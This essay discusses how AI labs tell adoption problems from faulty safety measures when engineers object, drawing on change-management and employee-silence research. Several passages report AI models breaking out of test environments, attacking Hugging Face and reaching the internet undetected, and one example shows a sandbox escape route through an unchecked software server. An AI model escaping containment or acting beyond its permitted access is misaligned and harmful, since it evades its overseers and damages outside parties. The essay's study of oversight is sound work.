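# When engineers object to an AI lab's safety decisions: fixing the rollout or changing the measure

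## Safety decisions at AI labs and the objections engineers raise

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, build the most capable AI models. Before one of these companies trains, uses or sells a new model, its staff judge how dangerous the model is and what to do about it. That judgement, with the tests and reasoning behind it, is the safety assessment. Safeguards are the steps the company then takes to reduce the risk, such as monitoring, limits on access, filters or delays. Engineers build the models, run the tests and work under the restrictions, and they sometimes object that an assessment or safeguard is too weak or unworkable.

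Two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the New York Times story *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). Executives answered that the tests had to move ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time (DT Next's reprint of the story). Some months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026).

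A hypothetical engineer at a similar lab trains models to use software tools. Since last month, a reviewer has had to approve her sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment that keeps a model away from the internet, before each training run. Approval takes four days, and the reviewer has passed all thirty of her runs without changing a setting. She writes to the head of safety that the check blocks her work and makes nobody safer. Something similar happened in August 2026, when OpenAI held up a good deal of research until the research met a tougher security standard, as The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said people were "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the training runs met the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI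 to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

Anyone responding to these engineers needs to know which objections call for a better rollout and which call for a different measure. A "measure" here is the assessment method, threshold or safeguard in dispute. A lab has an adoption problem when a sound measure fails because of how the lab explained, taught, staffed or equipped it. The measure itself is faulty if it would fail, or its burdens would outweigh its benefits, even if everyone applied it as intended. Training and extra staff can fix an adoption problem, but they can't fix a faulty measure and may entrench it.

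### How a lab reaches a safety decision

To make a safety decision, a lab runs tests, compares the results with a threshold, chooses safeguards and signs off. Every step requires judgement, which is one reason engineers have so much to object to.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, describes how the company tests its models. Before deployment, OpenAI runs evaluations that measure proxies for dangerous abilities and compares the results with performance levels set in advance. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, because better prompting and tools may draw out more later. Staff therefore add other evidence, such as attacks by human experts and expensive third-party evaluations,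 before they reach what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

The thresholds come from a safety framework, a lab's published policy linking what models can do to the safeguards they require. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets out two levels. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. For a Critical model, its *Preparedness Framework* also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. OpenAI has treated some models as over a threshold, without proof that they were, because it could not rule out the possibility.

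Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets its thresholds differently. One concerns models that automate AI research. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress ran at double the earlier rate and automation plausibly accounted for much of the increase. These conditions are unusually definite, but Anthropic concedes that, for its thresholds in general, it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed one.

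The choice of safeguards depends partly on the model's stage of development or use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out sandboxes for research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour at scale for outside release. OpenAI then assesses the remaining risk. If it is too high, the company undertakes not to deploy the model without further safeguards. If it is acceptable, the company records why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. In August and September 2026, OpenAI publicly took a new model, Astra, through much of this process. The company first thought that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity, ran more evaluations, and then concluded in *Path to Astra* that it was, which led to stronger safeguards.

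Anthropic ties safeguards to thresholds less closely than OpenAI does. It separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unilaterally. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. An engineer who objects at Anthropic will therefore more often have to dispute the company's reasoning, while one at OpenAI can point to a threshold and the safeguards attached to it. This difference may not last, because OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026.

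OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, reviews whether safeguards reduce severe risks enough and recommends approval, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee provides oversight. OpenAI presents material changes to its Frontier Governance Framework to the committee, and safety concerns from staff can reach it under the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

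At Anthropic, subject experts draft the Risk Report, and the company asks its own staff to criticize the methods, gaps and evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, receive the report and the criticism and jointly decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment may proceed. They then send their decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board approves changes to the policy. The board and the trust must also explicitly approve a Risk Report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much of the danger anyway.

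Published procedures show who is supposed to decide, but practice may differ. OpenAI employees told Frenkel and colleagues that many day-to-day security decisions lay with the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, according to DT Next. Who does the assessing is also disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). These details matter to an engineer with an objection. The invented engineer's sandbox check probably came from a security team applying a general requirement, and the people who approved the requirement may never have seen the check.

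### What an objection claims

Most objections from engineers concern one or more of four things: facts about the model or the test, drawbacks of the safeguard, flaws in how the lab made the decision, and how much risk is acceptable. Evidence can settle disputes about facts and drawbacks, and a review of the process can settle whether the lab decided properly. Only someone with authority can settle a disagreement about acceptable risk.

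**A fact about the model or the test.** After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders argued that the model involved had already reached OpenAI's Critical level. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune he thought a plain reading of the framework suggested this, because the model had worked on its own over a weekend and chained together several exploits for previously unknown flaws (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, 2026). OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. In September it named a separate model, Astra, as the first it was placing at that level.

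A claim like Johnson's needs to be answered with evidence, such as logs of what the model did, a repeat of the test, or a better test. OpenAI explained Astra's designation by describing a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. One weekend's logs cover a few targets, so testers would have to try the model on more. Even then, somebody would have to decide how many systems count as "many". At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer makes such judgement calls. An objection that looks purely factual often includes a small question of interpretation, and separating the two early saves time.

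OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Labs ration compute, the processing power used for training and testing. If the overhead falls evenly on every run, a team with a fixed ration completes five runs where it used to complete six. An engineer might object that the overhead is higher for her kind of work, or that a monitor using less compute would catch as much. A lab can test the first claim by running the same jobs with and without the monitor, and the second by giving the current and proposed monitors the same examples of bad behaviour, but neither test can settle whether five monitored runs are worth more than six unmonitored ones.

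An engineer may object to a flaw in how the lab made the decision. Suppose an Anthropic employee discovers that a Risk Report went to the chief executive without the internal criticism that the company's policy requires. Her complaint could be justified even if every conclusion in the report is correct, so test results would not answer it. Someone has to compare what happened with the required process, and if a step was missed, the people who decided need to reconsider with the missing material. OpenAI describes its own review of escalated safety concerns in similar terms, as a way to establish whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with sufficient information.

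**How much risk is acceptable.** Another Anthropic engineer might accept every figure in a Risk Report and still believe that a company isn't justified in imposing a high risk on the world just because its rivals do. No experiment will or should change her mind. The people with authority have to decide, and they owe her their reasons. OpenAI records the conditions under which a justification would lapse. This helps if the objector can see the record, because she then knows which findings would reopen the question.

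Most objections mix these claims, and a reply can easily address the wrong one. The OpenAI employees who wrote about monitoring made a claim of fact, that it fell short. According to the Times, the executives replied that the release date was a priority. Setting priorities may well have been their job, but their reply didn't address whether the monitoring was adequate.

The invented engineer's complaint also has two parts. The first is that the check delays her by four days a run, which is easy to confirm. The second is that it makes nobody safer, and thirty clean approvals are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If one sandbox in twenty had a serious fault, there would still be about a one-in-five chance of finding thirty sound ones in a row. Engineers may also set up their sandboxes more carefully because they know a reviewer will look. Or the reviewer may be approving everything unread,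 in which case the approvals don't show whether the sandboxes are sound. The head of safety could test this by slipping in a few deliberately faulty configurations and seeing how many the reviewer catches.

### Objections, misconduct and whistleblowing

An objection here means a stated disagreement with a safety measure, or with the decision to adopt, skip or weaken one. An engineer can object without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, whereas a report of misconduct alleges that somebody broke a rule and calls for an investigation of what that person did.

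OpenAI's policy for staff distinguishes misconduct from safety concerns. Misconduct covers breaches of law or company policy, including intentional violations of AI policies. OpenAI investigates it by gathering documents and interviewing people, and discipline may follow. An "AI Safety Concern" is a good-faith concern that the company's technology could cause harm, for instance because a safeguard is inadequate, and OpenAI states that its review of such concerns is not a formal investigation. About decisions that staff dislike but that colleagues reached honestly and after real debate, the company writes that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is fair, but a decision reached this way can still be mistaken.

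Safety concerns and misconduct can overlap. OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern, yet an intentional breach of the same framework could be misconduct. An engineer who sees that the lab skipped a required test will often not know whether anyone meant to skip it. She can report the skipped test without accusing anyone and leave the question of intent to people who can investigate it.

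OpenAI's definition of a safety concern also fits objections that a safeguard is too weak much better than objections that it is useless. Staff who think a safeguard is too weak are describing a risk of harm, and the policy gives them a route to senior leadership. An engineer who thinks a check wastes time can raise it only with her manager or in ordinary meetings, unless she can show that it makes things more dangerous, for example by pushing colleagues into workarounds, which are unofficial ways of working that avoid a safeguard.

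Whistleblowing usually means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone outside the normal chain of command who can act on it, such as a regulator. Legal definitions vary, and some laws also protect internal reports. An engineer who objects to a safety decision is asking the lab to reconsider it. She may become a whistleblower later if the lab refuses, but treating her as one from the start turns a technical disagreement into a legal matter before anyone has checked whether she is right.

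### When a measure is both badly introduced and badly designed

A safety measure can be faulty and also have an adoption problem, so finding one does not rule out the other.

Suppose the sandbox check takes four days because the lab has one reviewer for all its teams. That is an adoption problem, and two more reviewers would solve it. Suppose also that the reviewer's checklist covers the sandbox's network settings but omits the internal server from which the sandbox fetches software, and that a capable model could reach the internet through that server. That is a fault in the measure, since even a fully staffed team following the checklist exactly would miss it. If the lab only hires reviewers, engineers will get quick approval for insecure sandboxes, and if it only extends the checklist, each review will take longer and the queue will grow. The engineer who complained about the delay may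 not know about the server, so her complaint can be accurate and still lead the lab to fix the less important problem.

Complaints that a safeguard is too weak divide in the same way. A monitor may raise good alarms when nobody is on shift to read them, or it may miss the behaviour that matters, and from outside both look like a failed monitor. According to DT Next, OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that new safeguards had not stopped its latest model from getting onto the internet, and that a review had found earlier cases that went undetected. The cause could have been incorrect setup, a gap in the design, or both. To tell these apart, someone has to ask what would have happened if everyone had applied the safeguards exactly as intended.

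A safety measure can work and still be a mistake if its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. Engineers can measure what a safeguard catches and the drawbacks it has. Whether the benefits justify the drawbacks depends on how much risk the lab is willing to take, so the people who sign off on that risk must decide.

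## Why objections to a new measure are often read as resistance

A manager trained in change management will probably read the invented engineer's complaint about the sandbox check as resistance. For almost eighty years, researchers and consultants have described how employees resist new ways of working and how leaders can overcome this resistance, usually by explaining the change better, training people for it or giving them more say. If the complaint is resistance of this kind, the lab's problem is getting engineers to adopt the check, and it should leave the check itself unchanged.

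The idea goes back to Kurt Lewin, a psychologist who saw a workplace as a balance between forces that drive change and forces that restrain it. Managers who want change tend to push harder. As Schein explains in *Kurt Lewin's Change Theory* (1995), pushing often produces an immediate counterforce, and it is easier to remove whatever holds people back, because there is usually some pressure to change already. Suppose engineers are avoiding the sandbox check because the request form takes an hour to complete. The lab could shorten the form instead of sending another e-mail telling them to comply.

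### The pyjama factory experiment

Lewin's followers tried out his ideas at Harwood, a pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. Its managers often changed workers' jobs, and each time they faced grievances, lower output and resignations. In 1947 the personnel manager, Lester Coch, and the psychologist John French changed the jobs and piece rates (the pay per item) of four groups of workers, giving the groups different amounts of say in the changes. Coch and French reported in *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948) that the groups with more say did better.

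| Group | Say in the change | Output afterwards | Resignations in the first 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 pressers | None | Fell by about 20% and did not recover | 3 |
| 13 folders | Through representatives | Back to the old level in about two weeks | 0 |
| Two groups, of 8 and 7 | Everyone took part | Rose to about 15% above the old level | 0 |

Managers called the pressers into an office, told them that competition made the change necessary, and took questions. The folders heard a fuller explanation and chose representatives to help design the new jobs and set the rates. In the two smallest groups, everybody helped with both.

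After 32 days, managers broke up the pressers' group. About two and a half months later, they brought 13 of the 18 back together for a pressing job of similar difficulty, and this time everyone took part in planning it. Desmond and Wilson (2018) report in *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* that the group quickly reached the efficiency managers wanted. This second trial is the best evidence in the study because the same people who had fought one change accepted another, so their personalities can't have been the whole problem. Burnes (2015), in *Understanding Resistance to Change*, emphasizes that Coch and French thought resistance comes from the context of a change and not from the individual.

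Even so, the experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. It involved only 46 workers, and only one group got the ordinary treatment. That group did a different job from the others, and Lewin had already singled it out as a tight-knit team that held down its output and turned on a member who produced too much. The second trial only partly resolves this problem, because the group had by then lost five members, including the three who had resigned and were presumably among the unhappiest.

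The groups also heard different reasons for the change. Coch and French showed the participating groups two garments and said that one had sold for twice as much in 1946 as the other did in 1947. They told the pressers only about competitive pressure. The other groups might therefore have done better because they heard a more vivid explanation, rather than because they had a say. That explanation may also have been dishonest. Desmond and Wilson point out that consumer prices rose by 17% between June 1946 and March 1947, and they argue that a union official could have challenged the example.

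The dispute over pay matters more for anyone answering an objection. Harwood's workers had voted for a union only months before, and its job was to negotiate piece rates. The pressers filed grievances about their new rate. Coch and French replied that a check had found the rate slightly generous. In 1966, William Gomberg, who headed the union's engineering department, recalled that Coch showed him charts of Lewin's force fields and told him that the workers' aggressiveness was showing itself in restricted output. Gomberg thought the dispute was about the rate. He said that the two sides settled it and that nobody had told the union about the experiment. Harwood's owner, Alfred Marrow, called this last claim improbable, though he admitted that there had been no announcement.

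Both men had reputations to defend, and they were arguing almost twenty years after the event. But if Gomberg was even roughly right, the most cited study of resistance to change includes a group of workers with an ordinary complaint about money, which the researchers counted as a symptom of resistance. Researchers later repeated the experiment at other Harwood plants and in Norway, with the unions fully informed. Desmond and Wilson suggest that those studies may have attracted much less attention because they did less to confirm the hypotheses.

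### Matching remedies to causes

Paul Lawrence of Harvard Business School drew a more useful lesson from the Harwood results. In *How to Deal with Resistance to Change* (1954), he advised managers to treat resistance as a signal that something is going wrong, like pain in the body, rather than as something to overcome. He distinguished the technical side of a change, which is what people physically do differently, from its social side, which is how they expect it to affect their relationships at work. O'Reilly's *Overcoming Resistance*, a chapter written for managers of software teams, uses this distinction to warn them that even a perfect argument for the technical benefits may not end resistance.

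Lawrence thought a manager who meets resistance should look into the difficulty before repeating the case for the change. She might find a technical flaw that is easy to fix, but he expected that more often the change had upset the social arrangements people relied on to do their work. That may have been true of factories in the 1950s, but it is unclear whether it holds for a new monitor or sandbox check at an AI lab, since these are often first attempts that nobody has used at scale.

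In *Choosing Strategies for Change*, Kotter and Schlesinger (1979) matched ways of dealing with resistance to its causes, drawing on what they describe as dozens of successful and unsuccessful changes. They gave four reasons why people resist. People may expect to lose something they value, misunderstand the change or distrust whoever is behind it, weigh its benefits and drawbacks differently, or find any change hard to cope with. Kotter and Schlesinger recommended education for people who lack information or have been misled, and negotiation with a group that will clearly lose out and has the power to block the change. They suggested involving people in the design when managers don't have all the information they need, or when they need the commitment of people who could obstruct the change. Support, such as training or time off, helps people who are struggling to adjust. They also included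 manipulation and coercion, which they regarded as risky but sometimes necessary.

A head of safety could use this list to match her response to the objection. If engineers at her lab avoid a monitor because they think it reports their private messages to management, she can show them what it collects. If the monitor's overhead means a team will run a sixth fewer experiments, she should offer the team more compute or a later deadline, because explaining the monitor again would be insulting.

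The list also allows for the objectors being right. Kotter and Schlesinger warned that managers often assume they have all the relevant facts when they don't, and wrote that resistance is good for an organisation if the people resisting have analysed the situation more accurately than the people in charge. Slide-deck versions of the method tend to omit this possibility. It is more comfortable for a manager to conclude that objectors haven't understood the measure than that they have understood something the manager missed, because the second conclusion means more work.

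### What the account gets right

People do object to sound measures for reasons that have little to do with how well they work. The hypothetical engineer used to set up her own sandboxes, and now a reviewer who may know less about them has to approve each one. She might resent the review even if it took ten minutes. Harvard Business Review's *Overcome Resistance to Change with Two Conversations* (2022) describes how people's need for respect grows during change, especially if they are long-serving or used to have a lot of influence. Senior engineers at a fast-growing lab often fit both descriptions.

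Perhaps nobody has told her what the reviewer looks for or why the check began last month. Without an explanation, she will probably come up with her own, perhaps that the security team wants to look busy. She may also have had no training in the new configuration format, so she spends some of her four-day wait correcting requests that were sent back. None of these problems would show that the check is bad, and the lab could fix them all without changing the check.

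Engineers may also object because of how the lab has behaved in the past. Under scientific management, the system Frederick Taylor devised, managers timed each movement in a job to set a fair day's output. Workers often resisted. Locke (1982) observes that they are most likely to do so when they distrust management, and that managers often caused that distrust by cutting the rate of pay once people worked faster, which Taylor had warned them not to do. A lab can lose its engineers' trust in a similar way. If it called its last three restrictions temporary and then kept all of them, engineers will reasonably doubt that a fourth is temporary, however well somebody explains it.

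Wider research broadly supports this. *Change Recipients' Reactions to Organizational Change* (Oreg, Vakola and Armenakis, 2011) reviewed 79 quantitative studies published between 1948 and 2007. It grouped the influences on people's reactions into their personal characteristics, their workplace, how leaders carried out the change, what the change was, and whether people expected to gain or lose by it. People generally reacted more favourably when they trusted management, communication was clear and they had a chance to participate.

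Many such studies survey employees only once, asking how they feel about both their managers and the change, and people who like the change may rate their managers higher because of it. The more serious limitation for a lab is that the 79 studies cover how people reacted and what happened to them and their work afterwards, but don't show whether the people who reacted badly were right about the change.

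### Criticism from within the field

Some researchers who study organisational change have sharply criticised the resistance account. Lewin used "resistance" to mean a force in a whole system that affects managers as much as employees. Dent, in *Challenging "Resistance to Change"*, traces how later writers kept the term but lost this context, and came to treat resistance as something in employees' heads that managers had to overcome. Warrick (2025) also notes that Lewin did not use the word in its present sense.

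The shift had begun by 1948. In extracts on the quotation site Quotewise, Coch and French introduce Harwood's problem as resistance to "the necessary changes in methods and jobs", so they assume the changes are necessary before considering the workers' views. They explain the resistance as a mixture of individual frustration and group pressure. Burnes is right that they looked beyond the individual, but neither part of their explanation allows for the possibility that the change itself was bad.

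Sandy Piderit, in *Rethinking Resistance and Recognizing Ambivalence* (2000), argued that researchers had used "resistance" for three things: what people believe about a change, how they feel about it, and what they intend to do. The three can conflict. An engineer may believe the new monitor is a good idea, feel insulted that nobody consulted her, and still intend to use it. Her colleague might be calm, believe the monitor misses the most dangerous behaviour, and plan to write to the head of safety. A survey that rates both on one scale from "supportive" to "resistant" could give them the same score. Piderit also pointed out that people sometimes oppose a change on ethical grounds or to protect the organisation, and that a manager who calls this resistance has an excuse to ignore it.

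Jeffrey Ford, Laurie Ford and Angelo D'Amelio argued in *Resistance to Change: The Rest of the Story* (2008) that "resistance" is a label that the leaders of a change apply to other people's behaviour, and that it gives them a convenient explanation for why the change isn't going well. The leaders may have caused the trouble themselves by breaking earlier promises, overselling the change or refusing to listen. They may also be resisting their employees' ideas, though this is rarely called resistance. Ford and colleagues thought leaders could use objections, since people who argue about a change are at least thinking about it.

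Their point about labels fits AI labs well, because either side at a lab can propose a change. Engineers look resistant when they find a new safeguard unworkable, but they are also resisting a change when they want to keep longer tests that the lab is cutting to meet a release date. A hurried executive could have seen the OpenAI employees who warned that monitoring was inadequate as slow to adapt, but whether they were right doesn't depend on who was proposing the change.

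Desmond and Wilson trace the problem to the "unitarist" assumption that everyone in an organisation shares the goals that management sets. Following the industrial relations scholar Alan Fox, they contrast this with a "pluralist" view, in which managers and workers have separate and partly conflicting interests. A unitarist manager doesn't expect real conflict, so she will tend to attribute an objection to a misunderstanding or a troublemaker. At an AI lab, some conflicts are about interests, such as whose project gets the compute. Others are about how much danger the company may impose on the public, and employees who disagree with their managers about that may fully understand the company's position.

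Leaders can reply that they have to run the company. A frontier lab employs many smart people who enjoy arguing, and an objection that takes ten minutes to write may take two weeks to investigate. When OpenAI held up research in August 2026, it could hardly have debated its new security standard again with every team that was waiting. Some objectors are protecting their own convenience. A safeguard also gives little protection if it lapses whenever someone disputes it.

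I find this reply persuasive about reopening decisions, but it does not justify calling every objection resistance.

A manager can keep a measure in force while somebody spends an hour finding out whether an objection contains a new fact. Harvard Business Review advises a leader to listen and be open to changing her approach when people disagree on substantive grounds, perhaps because they have information she has not considered. It treats the need for respect as a separate source of resistance. A leader who mistakes a substantive objection for a need for respect may thank an engineer for her input but never check the server she was worried about.

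### When no objection can count against the measure

Consultants writing in the management magazine strategy+business list "Resistance is inevitable" as their first lesson. Suppose the head of safety believes this. If engineers accept the sandbox check, she concludes that it is a good check. If they object, she concludes that they are showing the usual resistance and need a better explanation. If they still object after the explanation, she concludes that the resistance is deep-seated. Nothing the engineers do could then show her that the check is faulty.

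A little arithmetic shows what is wrong with this. Say she starts out 70% confident that the check is sound, and thinks that engineers would accept a sound check 60% of the time and a faulty one 20% of the time. If they accept it, her confidence should rise to about 88%. If they object, it should fall to about 54%. She can't take the increase and refuse the decrease, because both follow from the same assumptions. She might instead believe that engineers object to sound and faulty checks equally often. Their objections would then tell her nothing, but neither would their acceptance, and she should stay at 70% either way. (Acceptance here means real agreement, and engineers who say nothing may not agree.)

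These figures concern only the fact that somebody objected. What the objector says is usually much better evidence. If forty engineers call the check a nuisance, the head of safety's confidence may shift very little, since people call many sound checks a nuisance. It should shift a lot if even one engineer writes that the checklist omits the server from which the sandbox fetches software, and somebody confirms this.

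An objecting engineer's motives matter less than managers tend to think. Kotter and Schlesinger describe a company president who proposed to appoint a vice president for new products. Over the next two months, the existing vice presidents each came up with six or seven reasons the arrangement might not work, and their objections grew louder until he shelved the idea. They had power to lose, which probably influenced them, but self-interested people can still be right, and they often have the strongest incentive to find flaws. The president could have checked each reason. If he shelved the idea only because the objections were loud, he learned no more about whether it would work than if he had ignored them.

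The resistance account can be made testable. A manager who thinks engineers object because they don't understand a check can predict that the complaints will fade once they do, and that the people who know the check best will complain least. She should write down these predictions before the training session. If the objections afterwards come mainly from the engineers who understand the check best, she has good reason to doubt her diagnosis. If the complaints fade, her diagnosis looks better, although some people may have given up. Only practical tests of the check can show whether it works.

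Assuming that engineers who object are always right because they do the work, and that managers defend safeguards only to protect themselves, is no better than reading every objection as resistance. Either assumption keeps people from finding out they are wrong, because it gives them a reason to dismiss whatever the other side says.

### Winning consent and improving the design

Participation can make people more willing to go along with a measure. It can also improve the measure, because the people who will use it know things that its designers don't. Managers often speak of "buy-in" as if the only purpose of participation were to make people more willing.

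We can't tell from the Harwood experiment which effect raised output. Workers who had helped to set a rate may have tried harder to meet it, or they may have found a quicker way of doing the job. Coch and French reported that the groups with full participation made suggestions so fast that the stenographer struggled to write them all down, so improvements to the design could well have contributed. But the researchers recorded output, resignations and hostility towards management, and either a better method or more willing workers could have improved all three.

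In an earlier experiment at the factory, Alexander Bavelas, another of Lewin's students, had one group discuss how to produce more and then vote on a target. Its output rose considerably, while groups that discussed the subject without voting improved only slightly. This suggests that making a commitment mattered more than exchanging ideas, but the evidence is weak. When French tried to repeat Bavelas's work, he got what he called "very different" results, which he attributed to his own inexperience at leading groups democratically.

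Researchers could separate the effects by giving a method that one group designed to a second group that had no part in designing it. If the second group did just as well, the design would explain the gain. If it did much worse, consent would explain more of the gain. Most of the research that Oreg and colleagues reviewed bears on consent, because it measured how people reacted to a change.

Consent is useful because engineers who accept a check are less likely to look for workarounds, and a lab cannot watch all of them all the time. But a lab can win consent by weakening the safeguard. Suppose it replaces the hypothetical engineer's four-day review with a box that she ticks to confirm that her sandbox is secure. Complaints would stop within a week, and staff survey results would suggest that the change had worked. Harwood wanted to make more pyjamas, and it measured how many it made. An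 AI lab wants fewer dangerous failures, but these are rare enough that it could go a long time without noticing that the tick-box catches none of them.

Participation can improve a design only if the design is still open to change. Harwood's managers first agreed to a joint committee with workers on condition that it not discuss wages or hours, though it eventually discussed both. In the 1947 experiment, workers could redesign their jobs, but Desmond and Wilson find no sign that the managers would have accepted a lower production target if the workers had chosen one. An AI lab may have good reasons not to reopen some questions, such as whether sandboxes need any check at all. When it consults engineers, it should tell them which questions are closed and ask about the parts it is prepared to change, such as the checklist, the form and the four-day wait.

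## How to find out what engineers think when many stay silent

Consulting engineers improves a safeguard only if they say what they know, and many won't. Suppose 100 engineers work under the sandbox check. Thirty think it is too slow, and another twenty think it misses a way for a model to reach the internet. Fifteen of the thirty complain, because a four-day delay is easy to prove and complaining about it offends nobody. Only two of the twenty speak up, since they would have to tell the security team that its check doesn't work. The head of safety hears these 17 complaints and concludes that almost nine in ten objections concern speed, when the true share is six in ten. She therefore hires more reviewers to shorten the delay.

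The bias could also run the other way. At a lab that prides itself on caution, an engineer may find it easier to call a safeguard too weak than to call it a waste of time. In both cases, managers hear a biased sample of engineers' objections, and counting those objections more carefully won't correct the bias.

Engineers who disagree but don't tell their manager usually tell someone else. Jeffrey Kassing, who studies communication at work, distinguished between dissent expressed to superiors, to colleagues, and to people outside the organisation. A manager who counts the complaints in her inbox is measuring only the first kind. An engineer who tells her team over lunch that the sandbox check is pointless won't be counted, and she may quietly find a workaround.

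### What people keep from their managers

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four remembered at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with their bosses. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. Another quarter could speak only to certain people or about certain subjects, and most of these could discuss a specific task or project but not a wider problem with the organisation. If engineers behave the same way, they will report a slow review but keep quiet about whether the lab should rely on such reviews at all.

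Fifteen of the 40 had kept quiet about a colleague's or boss's poor performance, and 14 about problems with how the organisation worked. Nine had not voiced disagreement with company policies or decisions, and eight had not raised concerns about ethics or fairness. A man at a not-for-profit said that he and his colleagues generally didn't tell project directors about "holes in the research process". Safety assessments are also research, and a director who isn't told about an assessment's flaws may assume it is sound.

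The most common fear, which 12 people mentioned, was being labeled something like "troublemaker" or "complainer". Eleven worried about damaging relationships they needed for their jobs, ten thought speaking up would change nothing, nine feared punishment, and eight didn't want to hurt somebody else. A policy against retaliation addresses only the fear of punishment. It can't stop colleagues from finding an objector tiresome and leaving her out of things. Managers can do more about the belief that speaking up changes nothing, because each objection they answer properly, even if they reject it, is evidence that objecting is worth the trouble.

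A whole team can stay silent about the same problem. Of the 34 people who had kept something back, 26 said that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. If a head of safety asks a team of ten for objections and hears none, all ten may still have the same objection.

Milliken and colleagues' list of reasons for staying silent is more useful than their percentages, which are a poor guide to how common silence is. They recruited volunteers from four part-time MBA classes at one university and told them what the study was about, so people with relevant experiences were probably more likely to take part. None of the volunteers worked anywhere like a frontier AI lab, and the interviews are more than twenty years old.

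Other research suggests that the problem extends beyond business students. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly. NYU Stern also reports that a later laboratory experiment and two surveys by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that people who feel they have little power compared with others at work are more likely to withhold concerns. At an AI lab, the engineers with the least power often run the tests.

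### Unspoken rules against speaking up

People don't always weigh the risks before they decide to keep quiet. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, ran four studies of the beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. In interviews at a large corporation, they found that such beliefs made employees reluctant to offer even suggestions meant to help the company. They then used a survey to see whether the beliefs were common elsewhere.

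*Implicit voice theories*, a 2012 post on the blog From the pages, lists five beliefs employees hold about speaking up. They assume that the boss identifies with the current way of doing things and will take criticism of it personally. They think they need solid data or a solution before they say anything, and that they shouldn't go over the boss's head or embarrass the boss. They also expect speaking up to have bad consequences for them.

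The belief that you need data before you object may do particular harm at an AI lab, because it is a good rule in most technical arguments. An engineer who suspects that a monitor misses a certain kind of behaviour usually doesn't have evidence yet, and getting it may take compute or access that she lacks. If she waits for proof, the lab may release the model first. The head of safety could say that she will accept hunches, and name the person responsible for testing them.

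Detert and Edmondson argued that people learn these rules early in life, which would explain why they stay silent even where it is safe to speak. Announcing that all views are welcome is therefore unlikely to be enough. One friendly executive can't make up for everybody else in the hierarchy either. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* drew on 89 interviews in four units of a high-tech multinational, two of which did research and development. It found that leaders at many levels, from supervisors to senior managers, influence whether employees think they can speak. An engineer may trust the head of safety and still say nothing because her team lead rolls his eyes at safety questions.

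### When each person knows part of the problem

Silence does the most damage when people know different things. Suppose a network engineer knows that the sandbox blocks direct access to the internet. An infrastructure engineer knows that the server supplying the sandbox's software has an outside connection, but assumes that models can't run commands on it. A tester has seen a model run commands on that server, but assumes that it has no outside connection. All three could sincerely say that the sandbox is secure, and they would discover their mistake only by sharing what they know.

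Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The facts each member of a group starts with favour the wrong choice, while all the facts together favour the right one. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps such groups. They asked students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good points and six bad ones. But each student saw only six points about each candidate: three good and three bad for the best one, and four good and two bad for each of the others.

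The students wrote down their preferences, and the researchers used these to form groups of three. Each group then discussed the candidates from memory and had to agree on one.

| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same weaker candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
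| Everyone had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

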